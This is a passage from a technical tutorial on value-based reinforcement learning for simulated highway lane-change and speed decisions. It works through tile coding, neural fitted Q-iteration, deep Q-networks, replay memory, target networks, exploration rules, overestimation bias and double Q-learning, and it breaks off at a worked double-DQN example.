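The update also lowered the value for a 32-metre gap, which the driver may never have encountered. With a table of exact distances, the driver would have had to learn about that gap separately. But the update lowered the value for an empty road too, although the transition contained no information about empty roads.

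This example works because the second feature already includes the physics of braking. If the designer had used the gap and the closing speed as separate features, a closing speed of 8 metres per second would lower the value by the same amount at 12 metres as at 60, and training could not correct this. The designer therefore has to know which combinations of variables matter. A textbook formula gives the combination for braking, but no such formula exists for predicting whether a driver two lanes away is about to move into the same gap.

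### Tile coding

Building features with tile coding requires less knowledge of the problem. It covers the range of a quantity with several overlapping grids, each shifted slightly from the last. Each tile in a grid is a feature, equal to 1 if the current measurement falls inside it and 0 otherwise. The value of an action is the sum of the weights of the active tiles, one from each grid.

For example, a designer could cover the gap to the car ahead with four grids of 16-metre tiles, each shifted by 4 metres from the last. One grid has boundaries at 0, 16 and 32 metres, the next at 4, 20 and 36, and so on. Gaps of 12 and 14 metres fall into the same four tiles, so an update at 12 metres has its full effect at 14. Gaps of 12 and 18 metres share three tiles, and 12 and 26 share one, so the same update has three quarters of its effect at 18 metres, a quarter at 26 and none from 28 metres onwards.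 The driver can therefore apply what it learns to similar gaps and still learn different actions for 12 and 26 metres.

Size becomes a problem again when one grid has to cover many quantities. Five tiles are enough for gaps up to 64 metres, and another five could cover relative speed. One car then needs 25 tiles per grid, or 100 weights per action with four grids. But a single grid over the distances and speeds of all nine cars would have $5^{18}$ tiles, almost 4 trillion, far more than the number of rows in the table it was meant to replace.

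Separate grids for each car need only 900 weights per action, but the value is then a sum of nine independent contributions. Such a sum cannot represent that a slow car ahead matters much more when cars in both neighbouring lanes block the way out. Grids for every group of three cars could represent this, but they would need 5.25 million weights per action. In practice the designer would pick a few important groups, which again means choosing features by hand.

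### Neural fitted Q-iteration

Linear methods can perform well on small problems. *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* (Riedmiller, 2005) cites work by Lagoudakis and Parr in which a linear method with well-chosen features learned, after 750 practice episodes, to balance a pole for about 300 seconds, the full length of the test. The pole's state is only two numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing, whereas a driver watching nine cars has eighteen numbers to consider, plus the lane.

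A neural network can learn its own features. It consists of layers of units, each computing a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and training adjusts the weights in every layer.

This makes the side effects of an update harder to control. In the linear example, the features determined how much each value changed, but an update to a network also changes the features, so values can shift in situations unrelated to the transition. Riedmiller considered this the main reason training on one transition at a time was slow and unreliable, typically taking tens of thousands of episodes. A driver who cruises along an empty road for 100 steps makes 100 updates. Any of them could distort the values for emergency braking, and the empty road provides no braking transitions to correct the distortion.

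Neural fitted Q-iteration counters this by training on old transitions along with new ones:

1. Store every transition, consisting of the observation, the action and the next observation. The designer can compute the rewards afterwards, so changing the reward weights doesn't require new driving.
2. Use the current network, $Q_k$, to compute a target $y_l = r_l + \gamma \max_b Q_k(o'_l, b)$ for every stored transition $l$.
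3. Keep these targets fixed and train the network to minimise the total squared error, $\sum_l \left(Q(o_l,a_l) - y_l\right)^2$, sweeping through the whole set several times. The result is $Q_{k+1}$.
4. Go back to step 2. In one variant, the driver first acts on the new values for an episode and adds the resulting transitions to the set.

If a change to the weights improves the fit for an empty road but worsens it for emergency braking, the error on the stored braking transitions rises and training pushes the weights back. This protects only situations in the stored set. The targets still come from the network's own estimates, so errors can pass from one round to the next.

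The method needed little experience in Riedmiller's tests. With 200 random practice episodes, about two minutes of real time, all 50 training runs learned to balance the pole for the full 300 seconds in every test. He also tried a task in which an underpowered car must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb another. The best policy from each run reached the top in 28.7 steps on average, after about 300 episodes. A table with 125,000 entries averaged 29.0 steps after 300,000 episodes. Riedmiller does not present this as a true comparison, and the average of the best policies does not show that performance stayed at that level. Still, a thousandfold difference in episodes is hard to explain without generalisation.

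By 2008, the method was controlling the speed of a toy car that had to go as fast as possible without flying off its track, according to *data efficient rl*, a web page of demonstrations of such methods. Musavi and colleagues adopted it for three-dimensional airspace, where they considered a table impractical. They simulated 188 crewed aircraft and three uncrewed ones, with starting positions from real traffic over Colorado. At each step, a pilot could turn left, turn right, climb, descend or go straight. The researchers refitted the network at the end of each episode and stopped training when the average reward settled.

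However, the inputs to their network were still very coarse. For example, it received only the sign of each angle, although Musavi and colleagues point out that exact angles would also work. The possible inputs give 20,250 observations and 101,250 action values, about 8 percent of the number in the earlier two-dimensional table. A table could easily have held them, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a network handles an observation space too large for a table.

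The growing set of transitions would be a serious problem for highway driving. Refitting after every 100-step episode, with only one sweep each time, would process 100 transitions, then 200, and so on up to the 500,000 of a full training run. The total would be 1.25 billion, 2,500 times as many as training once on each new transition, and a proper fit takes several sweeps. Doubling the length of training would roughly quadruple the work. Deep Q-networks also store past transitions, but they train on small random samples instead of refitting to the whole set.

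## How a deep Q-network estimates action values

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, a formula whose parameters Q-learning adjusts. The driver feeds in an observation and gets back the seven action values that one row of the table would hold.

### From nineteen inputs to seven values

In the 2020 highway model of Albaba and Yildiz, nineteen numbers go into the network: the distance and relative speed of each of nine cars, plus the driver's own lane. They then pass through several layers. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write a layer as a multiplication by a matrix of weights $W$, plus a list of constants $b$, followed by a nonlinear function $A$. With two hidden layers, the whole calculation is

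$$h_1 = A(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = A(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad Q = W_3 h_2 + b_3$$

Here $x$ is the list of nineteen inputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of the hidden layers, and $Q$ is the list of seven action values. A common choice for $A$ is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Without the nonlinear function, the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, and the network would have the same limits as linear function approximation. With the rectifier, a single unit can respond to a combination of inputs. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\ v - 0.5g + 2)$ for a closing speed $v$ and a gap $g$ to the car ahead. Its output is 4 when the closing speed is 8 metres per second and the gap is 12 metres. The output drops to 0 if the gap is 26 metres instead, or if the gap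 is still 12 metres but the closing speed is only 0.2 metres per second. Units in the next layer can combine several such signals, for example to detect that the car ahead is too close while cars block both neighbouring lanes. The network learns the weights for these combinations during training, so the designer doesn't choose them.

The network has one output per action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the DQN with this design so that one pass would give every action's value. Riedmiller's neural fitted Q-iteration took the action as an extra input, so comparing seven actions required seven passes.

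Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018), in *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used two hidden layers of 512 units for a similar highway problem. With nineteen inputs and seven outputs, a network of that size has the following number of parameters:

| Part of the network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 19 inputs to 512 units | 10,240 |
| 512 units to 512 units | 262,656 |
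| 512 units to 7 action values | 3,591 |
| Total | 276,487 |

The nine-car table has 13.6 billion action values, or about 49,000 for each of the network's 276,487 parameters. At 8 bytes per number, the network takes up 2.2 MB and the table 108 GB. Observing a tenth car would add 1,024 weights to the network and make the table nine times as large. But the network has too few parameters to store each value independently, so changing one weight changes the values of a great many situations.

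### One update by hand

Training compares the network's value for an action with a target and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. For a batch of $m$ transitions, the loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(y_j - Q(o_j,a_j;w)\right)^2, \qquad y_j = r_j + \gamma \max_b Q(o'_j,b;w^-)$$

The network's current weights are $w$, while $w^-$ are the weights of the target network, an older copy that supplies the targets. If the action ended in a crash, there is no next decision and the target is just the reward. For a single transition, the update is

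$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(y - Q)\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial w}$$

where the step size $\alpha$ absorbs a factor of 2. Each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the output. In a table, an entry affects only its own value, so this formula reduces to the tabular update.

Suppose a driver is stuck behind a slow car, and a car in the left lane is 20 metres back and approaching at 8 metres per second. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a network with one hidden unit and varies only one input, the gap $g$ to the car behind in the left lane, in tens of metres. The unit computes $h = \max(0,\ 2g + 1)$, and the network estimates the value of moving left as $4h - 1.75$. At 20 metres, $g$ is 2, $h$ is 5 and the estimated value is 18.25.

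The driver receives −1 for the effort, and the target network gives the best action in the open lane a value of 30. The target is −1 + 0.975 × 30 = 28.25, so the error is 10. With a step size of 0.004, each parameter changes by 0.04 times its effect on the output:

| Parameter | Before | Effect on the value | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight | 4 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Output constant | −1.75 | 1 | −1.71 |
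| Hidden weight | 2 | 8 | 2.32 |
| Hidden constant | 1 | 4 | 1.16 |

At 20 metres, the hidden unit now gives 5.8, and the value of moving left is 4.2 × 5.8 − 1.71 = 22.65. The same update changes the value at gaps the driver has never encountered:

| Gap to the car behind | Value before | Value after | What happens if the driver moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m (never visited) | 19.85 | 24.60 | no crash |
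| 20 m (visited) | 18.25 | 22.65 | no crash |
| 15 m (never visited) | 14.25 | 17.78 | crash |

The last column assumes that the lane change takes one second and that the car behind then brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared. That car gains 8 metres during the lane change and needs another 9.1 metres to lose its closing speed, so a gap of 17.1 metres is just enough. The update at 20 metres correctly raised the value at 22 metres, but it also raised the value of a manoeuvre that ends in a crash.

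The estimated values of other actions can change too, even though the transition contains no information about them. For example, if the value of maintaining speed is 3 times the hidden unit's output plus a constant, it rises by 2.4 when the output rises from 5 to 5.8.

### When generalisation helps

Generalisation works well when the correct values change gradually or when situations differ only in ways that do not matter. A network can learn not to move left in front of a close, approaching car from far fewer crashes than a table needs, because the weights attached to that car affect the output whatever the other eight cars are doing.

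A deep Q-network estimates action values poorly where a small change in the input reverses the outcome. At a gap of 17.1 metres, the correct value of moving left jumps from the value of a crash to the value of a successful lane change. A network with rectifiers is continuous, so it can only approximate this jump with a very steep slope. Training needs examples close to the boundary on both sides to put the slope in the right place.

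Suppose the driver has crashed when moving left into a 14-metre gap and has moved safely into a 20-metre gap, and the network's estimates for the gaps in between follow a straight line. A safe lane change has a value of 20 and staying in the lane has a value of 2. If a crash has a value of −5, moving left has the higher estimate for gaps above 15.7 metres, so the driver will accept some gaps that lead to a crash. If a crash has a value of −50, moving left has the higher estimate only above 18.5 metres, so the driver will refuse some gaps that are large enough. A larger crash penalty therefore makes the driver err more towards caution in this example, although a real network's estimates need not follow a straight line.

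A network that receives the measured distances can estimate different action values for gaps of 12 and 26 metres if it is trained on enough examples of both, whereas a coarse table that puts both gaps in the same row must give them the same values.

### The training loop

The full procedure repeats the following steps:

1. **Act.** The driver feeds its observation into the network and chooses an action, usually one with a high value but sometimes another for the sake of exploration.
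2. **Store.** The program adds the observation, action, reward and next observation to the replay memory. When the memory is full, the newest transition overwrites the oldest.
3. **Sample.** The program draws a small batch of transitions at random from the memory. Mnih and colleagues and Hoel and colleagues both draw 32.
4. **Compute targets.** The target network supplies the highest next action value for each transition that did not end in a crash.
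5. **Take a gradient step.** The program changes the weights of the main network slightly to reduce the loss on the batch.
6. **Refresh the target network.** Every so often, the program copies the main network's weights into it.

Hoel and colleagues simulated a highway that ends after 800 metres, but they wanted a driver for an endless road. They therefore kept the last transition of each episode that ended without a crash out of the memory, so that the network would not learn that rewards stop there.

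### Why the program replays old transitions

Consecutive transitions are very similar, so if the network trains on them in order, a long stretch of empty road can distort its values for emergency braking. The policy also determines which data the network trains on next. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, when moving left has the highest estimated value, most of the training data come from the left-hand side. If moving right then becomes the highest-valued action, the data shift to the right-hand side, and the weights can oscillate or diverge.

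The replay memory addresses both problems by mixing transitions from different times and different versions of the policy. In the lane-change example, a stored crash at 15 metres would pull the value at that gap back down whenever it was sampled. Long-Ji Lin proposed the technique in 1992. Replay requires an off-policy method such as Q-learning because most of the stored actions come from older policies.

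Replay also lets the network learn from each transition repeatedly. With one batch of 32 per step, the program draws each transition 32 times on average before overwriting it. This average does not depend on the size of the memory, because each transition in a memory of $N$ is drawn an average of $32/N$ times per step and stays for $N$ steps. Over 500,000 steps, training processes 16 million samples, compared with at least 1.25 billion for neural fitted Q-iteration.

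The size of the memory determines how long a rare event remains available for training. Albaba and Yildiz store 2,000 transitions, or 20 full episodes, while Hoel and colleagues store 500,000. In the smaller memory, an unusual crash disappears after 2,000 further steps. If no similar crash happens in the meantime, no later batch will correct the network when updates from ordinary traffic raise the value of the action that caused the crash.

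Uniform sampling also gives a crash the same weight as a second of uneventful driving, a limitation that Mnih and colleagues point out. Prioritised replay draws a transition more often if its error, the gap between the network's value and its target, is large. In the version Murphy describes, a small constant is added to the error, and the sampling probability is proportional to the result raised to a power $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a transition with an error of 10 is drawn about ten times as often as one with an error of 0.1. With $\alpha = 0$, sampling is uniform.

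*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that removing replay caused a severe drop in performance in the Atari experiments. This suggests that replay does more than reduce the amount of driving needed for training.

### What the target network does

Raising a table's entry for changing lane moves it closer to its target, because the open-lane entry doesn't change. Updating a network can move the target as well. In the example above, the value of changing lane rose by 4.4. If the open-lane value rose by the same amount and the program used the current network to compute the target, the target would rise by 0.975 × 4.4 = 4.29, and the error would shrink by only 0.11. If the open-lane value rose by more than about 4.51, the error would grow. A rise that large is quite possible, since the value at 22 metres rose by 4.75.

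The target network keeps the targets fixed for a while so that the main network's estimates can move closer to them. The 2013 algorithm had no separate target network; DeepMind added one in the 2015 version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that both the target network and replay dramatically improve performance. These improvements do not establish whether freezing the targets is enough to prevent instability.

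The designer has to choose how often to refresh the copy. Hoel and colleagues refresh it every 30,000 training iterations. Murphy describes another option: updating it a little at every step by keeping 99.9 percent of each old weight and adding 0.1 percent of the new one. After about 693 steps, half of any old value is gone.

Refreshing the copy infrequently delays learning because information about later rewards reaches the targets only when the copy changes. The open lane earns 1 per step and is worth 40 in total. Even if a network fits its targets perfectly, its estimate starts at 0 and reaches only 1 before the first refresh, about 9 after ten periods and 36.8 after a hundred.

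Albaba and Yildiz's pseudocode includes a target network but no step that updates it. The write-up presumably omits this step, because if the target network kept its random starting weights, the value estimates for earlier decisions would never reflect later rewards.

### Choosing actions during training

The simplest exploration rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability $\varepsilon$, the driver picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest value. Mnih and colleagues started with $\varepsilon$ at 1, making every action random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames. With seven actions, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 gives each of the six lower-valued actions a probability of 1.4 percent, whether the action looks almost as good as the best or looks certain to cause a crash.

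Boltzmann exploration takes the size of the difference into account:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(o,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(o,b)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls the randomness. Albaba and Yildiz lower it from 50 to 1 during training. The table shows both rules for a driver with only three actions, using the values 38 and 37.05 from the stuck driver and a made-up value of 28 for hard braking.

| Action | Value | Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | Boltzmann, $T$ = 50 | Boltzmann, $T$ = 1 |
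|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane | 38 | 93.3% | 35.7% | 72.1% |
| Maintain speed | 37.05 | 3.3% | 35.0% | 27.9% |
| Brake hard | 28 | 3.3% | 29.2% | 0.003% |

At a temperature of 1, the driver maintains speed more than a quarter of the time when doing so is only slightly worse than the best action. Albaba and Yildiz chose the rule to make the driver's behaviour somewhat random, which suits a model of human drivers, who do not all act alike in the same situation. But if the network wrongly gives hard braking a very low value, the driver will almost never try it and discover the mistake. Under epsilon-greedy, the driver would keep trying it at a steady rate.

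The effect of the temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward weight by ten would leave the best policy unchanged, but the gap in value between changing lane and maintaining speed would grow from 0.95 to 9.5. At a temperature of 1, the driver would then maintain speed less than once in 10,000 decisions. A designer who changes the weights to make a driver more aggressive may also change how predictable that driver is.

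### Inputs for a varying number of cars

A network with nineteen inputs needs exactly nine cars. If the road has fewer, the designer has to fill the gaps with stand-in values, and if it has more, the driver ignores the rest. In the model of Albaba and Yildiz, each input has a fixed meaning, such as the distance to the nearest car ahead in the lane to the left. Hoel and colleagues instead list eight cars, each with its position, speed and lane. The same traffic can be listed in 8! = 40,320 orders, and an ordinary network has separate weights for each place in the list, so what it learns about a dangerous car listed third does not automatically carry over to one listed fourth.

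Hoel and colleagues solve this by applying the same small set of weights to every car, a technique known as convolution:

1. For each car separately, two layers turn its three numbers into 32 features.
2. For each feature, the network keeps only the highest value among the eight cars. This step is called max pooling, and its result does not depend on the order of the cars.
3. The network combines these 32 numbers with three more, the ego driver's speed and whether there is a lane to the left and to the right. A layer of 64 units then leads to the outputs.

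With six actions, the convolutional network has 3,878 parameters, compared with 280,070 for the ordinary network. When controlling both speed and lane changes, the convolutional network completed every test episode without a collision, while the ordinary network completed 86 percent. The ordinary network still performed worse even when trained longer, for 20 million iterations.

Max pooling can preserve the fact that at least one car is close behind in the left lane, but not how many there are or whether one car is blocking another. Set-based networks have a similar weakness. They also handle any number of cars by processing each one with shared weights and then pooling or adding the results. Contreras, Poh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Level Decision Making with an Interaction-Aware Attention-Based Network*, argue that combining all the cars into one summary makes their interactions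 hard to represent.

For each pair of cars, an attention network computes a score for how relevant one car is to the other. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the cars' features. Ten cars require 100 scores, and 126 cars require 15,876. Contreras and colleagues reduce the number of scores by comparing each car with a fixed set of four learned summaries instead, so 125 surrounding cars require 500 scores.

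The extra detail does not help everywhere. In their highway tests, both attention networks completed all 500 runs, while a standard set-based network stopped early in 8.8 percent of them. At an intersection, their new network drove faster than the set-based one but stopped early more often, in 43.2 percent of runs compared with 32.6 percent. They trained all the networks with a method that adjusts the policy directly, so these findings about input design may not carry over fully to Q-learning.

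### From Atari games to later agents

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind developed the DQN to play Atari 2600 video games. Their network received the last four frames of the screen, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. It needed several frames because a single one shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Two convolutional layers detected local patterns in the frames, a layer of 256 units combined them, and the output layer estimated the value of each joystick action, of which there were between 4 and 18 depending on the game.

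Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each of seven games for 10 million frames, with the same design and almost identical settings. The networks scored higher than all earlier learning methods on six games and beat an expert human player on three. In the racing game Enduro, one of the three, the network averaged 470 points and the human 368. But in Seaquest, a submarine game, the network averaged 1,705 and the human 28,010. The researchers attribute such shortfalls to the need for a strategy that extends over long periods.

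To use the same step size in every game, they replaced each positive reward with 1 and each negative reward with −1. This would be dangerous in driving. Li and colleagues' reward, for example, weights safe-zone violations by 10,000 and effort by 1, and the replacement would erase the difference between a near-collision and an unnecessary lane change. Hoel and colleagues leave the rewards unchanged and limit the error in each update to between −1 and 1, which also prevents very large steps.

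By 2015, the DQN had outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games and reached over 75 percent of a professional tester's score on more than half of the games, according to Kumaran and Hassabis. In Breakout, where the player knocks out a wall with a bouncing ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would get behind the wall and destroy it. The benefit comes only after many moves, so one-step updates can support fairly long plans. However, *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

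Later agents kept the basic method and improved its parts. Rainbow, from 2018, combined six changes, including prioritised replay and targets that add up three real rewards before using an estimated value. Another is the dueling network, which splits each action value in two:

$$Q(o,a) = V(o) + A(o,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_b A(o,b)$$

$V$ measures how good the situation is whatever the driver does, $A$ measures how much better one action is than another, and $n$ is the number of actions. Separating $V$ from $A$ is useful in traffic because the values of different actions are often close, as with 38 and 37.05. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found that in Enduro the $V$ part responded to the road, while the $A$ part responded only when cars were immediately in front.

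By 2020, an agent called Agent57 had passed human performance on all 57 games in the standard collection. Murphy reports that it needed 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at 60 frames per second. A successor, MEME, reduced this to 200 million frames, or about 39 days. These results show that value-based methods can handle long, complex tasks. They are weaker evidence about traffic, where other road users also make decisions and a crash that occurs once in a million miles still matters.

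### Rare events, fine control and convergence

A network can generalise only from the experience that exploration provides. Suppose a driver can escape a collision only by taking three particular actions in a row, none of which currently has the highest value. With epsilon-greedy exploration at 0.1, the driver will choose that sequence on average once in $70^3$ = 343,000 attempts. A training run of 500,000 steps would contain only one or two successes, even if the driver faced the same emergency at every step. Murphy points out that epsilon-greedy explores equally in all situations, though it would be better to explore more where the values are uncertain.

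In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) dealt with a similar problem in two games where rewards are very rare. They started training from points that human players had reached, and the results improved substantially. A traffic simulator could likewise start episodes just before a near-collision in recorded traffic. Hoel and colleagues took a related approach by making the surrounding cars change speed more often than they would on a real highway. They also warn that their driver can handle only the types of situation it meets in training. Exploration by the ego driver does little to add new types, because it varies the ego driver's actions and many rare events begin with another driver's action.

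The list of actions is also fixed. In the model of Albaba and Yildiz, a driver who chooses ordinary braking gets a random rate between 0.5 and 2.5 metres per second squared. If the car ahead is 15 metres away and the gap is closing at 8 metres per second, braking steadily at 2.5 prevents a crash, but braking at 1.5 does not. The driver can choose ordinary braking and risk getting too low a rate, or brake hard, but it cannot choose exactly 2.5. A longer list gives finer control, and Contreras and colleagues extend a standard list of five actions to nine. But combining ten accelerations with three lane choices would already require 30 outputs, and the network would need experience of each action. If actions are continuous, finding the one with the highest value requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. One solution is to train a second network to predict the best action.

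The convergence proof for Q-learning also no longer applies, because it assumes that each value is stored separately, so that correcting one leaves the others unchanged, and that every action is tried repeatedly in every state. A network meets neither condition. Murphy describes a 2024 proof that value learning with a network can converge if the design keeps the network's internal signals and final weights within bounds and the last hidden layer is wide enough. The highway networks of Hoel and colleagues and of Albaba and Yildiz were designed before this result. Even a network that converges may have the wrong value for a 15-metre gap if the driver has only tried 20-metre gaps.

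## Overestimation: how taking the maximum turns error into optimism

Q-learning systematically overestimates action values. Its target includes the highest estimated value among the next actions, and an action is more likely to have the highest estimate if that estimate is too high. The resulting upward errors do more harm than errors that cancel out, with some targets too high and others too low.

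Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two is 11 in three of the four combinations and 9 in the other, so it averages 10.5.

The argument works for any number of actions and any kind of error. The maximum is never below the estimate for a particular action, so its average is never below that action's average estimate. This is true of every action, including the one with the highest average, and therefore

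$$E\left[\max_b Q(o',b)\right] \ \ge\ \max_b E\left[Q(o',b)\right]$$

The two sides are equal only if the same action has the highest estimate every time.

### How large the bias can get

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for $n$ actions with the same true value, assuming independent errors spread evenly between $-e$ and $e$. The $n$ errors divide that range into $n+1$ gaps, each with an average length of $2e/(n+1)$. The largest error is one gap below the top, so on average it is

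$$e - \frac{2e}{n+1} = e\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With seven actions this comes to 0.75$e$. Multiplying by a discount factor of 0.975 gives an average error of 0.73$e$ in the target.

Bootstrapping then compounds the error, because each target includes 97.5 percent of the bias $B$ already in the next values and adds another 0.73$e$. The bias rises until $B = 0.975B + 0.73e$, which gives $B$ = 29$e$. It is 6.5$e$ after ten rounds of updates and 27$e$ after a hundred. If the errors go up to 1, an open lane worth 40 will eventually be valued at 69. The bias stays finite only because $e$ is constant; if the errors grow with the values, the values can grow without limit.

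This is a worst case, since it requires all seven actions to be equally good at every step. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to its maximum in navigation, where many movements lead to equally good places, and close to zero in games with few good moves. Highway driving includes both kinds of situation. On an open road several actions are nearly equally good, but a driver closing fast on a lorry may have only one good option.

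The bias also depends on the discount factor. The total is 6.75$e$ with a discount factor of 0.9 and 74$e$ with 0.99. A higher discount factor raises the true values too, but it barely changes the differences between actions, which determine the choice. For the driver stuck behind another car, raising the discount factor from 0.975 to 0.99 more than doubles the possible bias, but the advantage of changing lane now rather than one step later only grows from 0.95 to 0.98.

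Thrun and Schwartz used similar reasoning to work out how accurate the values must be. In their example, the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Discounting makes the values of neighbouring steps almost equal when the goal is far away, so a small bias can reverse their order. With seven actions and a goal 60 steps away, by their formula, learning is expected to fail if errors exceed 0.0084. They also trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle, and learning failed completely with a discount factor of 0.98. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

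### When the bias changes the driver's choices

If every action value is 29 too high, the driver behaves as before. The value of changing lane rises from 38 to 67 and that of maintaining speed from 37.05 to 66.05, so changing lane is still better by 0.95. But if only the value of maintaining speed is too high, an excess of 1 reverses the choice.

The bias usually differs between actions, because the bias in an action's value comes from the estimates for the situation that follows it. Those estimates are worst where the driver has little experience. Suppose that entering a tight gap is worth 36 and staying in the lane is worth 38. The driver has seldom been in a tight gap, so its estimates there have errors of up to 4, compared with 0.5 in its own lane. By Thrun and Schwartz's formula, a single update can add an average of up to 2.9 to the value of entering the gap, but only 0.4 to the value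 of staying. With those additions, entering the gap looks better than staying, at 38.9 against 38.4.

Researchers have noticed this pattern in several kinds of vehicle control. *Trajectory-Initialized Neural Double Q-Routing for Large-Scale Overhead Hoist Transport Systems* (2026) reports that overestimation in routing factory vehicles is worse where the options have similar values and few visits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, warn that overestimation may favour driving actions with little data behind them. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025) says that unfamiliar combinations of situation and action are a safety risk for a lane-changing vehicle, because the vehicle can learn to prefer poor actions.

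Overestimation partly corrects itself during training. A driver who overvalues tight gaps enters more of them, and the resulting crashes lower the driver's estimate of their value. But this only works for situations that come up in training, and only while the crashes remain in the replay memory.

Under Boltzmann exploration, an overvalued action can affect behaviour even when its value is not the highest. At a temperature of 1, overestimating an action's value by 1 multiplies its odds against any other action by about 2.7. The stuck driver normally favours changing lane over maintaining speed by 2.6 to 1, and overestimating the value of maintaining speed by 1 makes the odds about even. If entering a gap is worth 5 less than staying and these are the only two options, the driver enters 0.7 percent of the time. Overestimating the value of entering by 3 raises this to 12 percent, and traffic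 made up of such drivers will have far more risky merges than the designer's reward weights imply.

### The bias in tables and in networks

Tabular Q-learning has this bias too. Van Hasselt (2010) showed in *Double Q-learning* how severe it can be, using simulated roulette in which a player can place any of 170 bets or walk away. Each one-dollar bet loses about 5 cents on average, and walking away is worth 0. After 100,000 rounds in which Q-learning updated every action, its estimates for the bets were all between \$22.63 and \$22.67 with a step size of $1/n$, and still about \$9.60 with $1/n^{0.8}$. The bias was almost the same for every bet, but walking away had none because it ends the game and its target contains no maximum, so a player who trusted these values would always keep betting.

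A crash ends the episode, so its target contains no inflated next value. Overestimation therefore makes a crash that is sure to happen look even worse compared with driving on. But it does not protect a driver who wrongly expects to get through a tight gap, because the estimate for that move includes the inflated value of driving on afterwards.

The roulette values would eventually become correct, because a table's errors come from random rewards and random next situations, which average out over enough visits. A network also has errors that remain even when nothing is random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, by van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, demonstrates this with ten actions whose true values are equal in every situation. The researchers fitted a curve to each action's exact values at a few points, leaving out different points for different actions. In almost every situation,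 the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. More flexible curves matched all the points they were given but had larger errors between them, which made the overestimation worse.

They also proved a lower bound that does not require independent errors. If $m$ actions have the same true value and their errors average to zero, with a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For seven actions with a mean square error of 1, the overestimate is at least about 0.41.

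*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the side effects of training on small batches leave an error that neither more data nor a larger network can remove.

Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured the bias in both a table and a DQN. In a small grid world with random rewards, the table overestimated the value of the starting position by 14.43, when the correct value was 0.36. In CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing task with no random rewards, the DQN overestimated the starting value by 1,459, when the correct value was about 181. The tasks and discount factors differ, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the error comes from using a network. Lowering the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.97 cut the CartPole error to 3.47, and the DQN balanced the pole just as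 well. This remedy is easy to apply, but a driver with a lower discount factor gives less weight to the later consequences of a manoeuvre.

The maximum causes the overestimation, not bootstrapping by itself. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes an experiment that added zero-mean random errors to the next action values. The values settled above the correct ones when the target used the maximum, but the errors had very little effect when the target used an average over the policy's actions. The Jaakkola algorithm, which trained the earlier level-k drivers, also estimates values without a maximum, so replacing it with a DQN introduced a bias that the earlier value estimates did not have.

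### Double Q-learning

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to say how much that action is worth. Van Hasselt's double Q-learning separates the two jobs. It keeps two tables, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and at each step updates one of them at random. An update to $Q^A$ is

$$Q^A(o,a) \leftarrow Q^A(o,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\,Q^B(o',a^*) - Q^A(o,a)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_b Q^A(o',b)$$

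where $\arg\max$ means the action with the highest value. Updates to $Q^B$ swap the two tables.

In the example with two actions worth 10, the action with the highest value in the first table still tends to be overvalued. But the second table learned from different experience, so its estimate for that action is 9 or 11 with equal probability and averages 10. Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the correct values under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning. In the roulette game, the values approached the correct ones much faster than with ordinary Q-learning.

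Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced in 2015, applies the idea to networks without adding a second one to train. A DQN already has a main network with weights $w$ and a target network with older weights $w^-$. The two methods differ only in the target:

$$y^{\text{DQN}} = r + \gamma\,\max_b Q(o',b;w^-)$$

$$y^{\text{Double}} = r + \gamma\,Q\left(o',\ \arg\max_b Q(o',b;w);\ w^-\right)$$

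Suppose the driver has just changed lane at a cost of 1, and only two next actions matter:

| Next action | Main network | Target network |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed | 30 | 31 |
| Accelerate | 33 | 29 |

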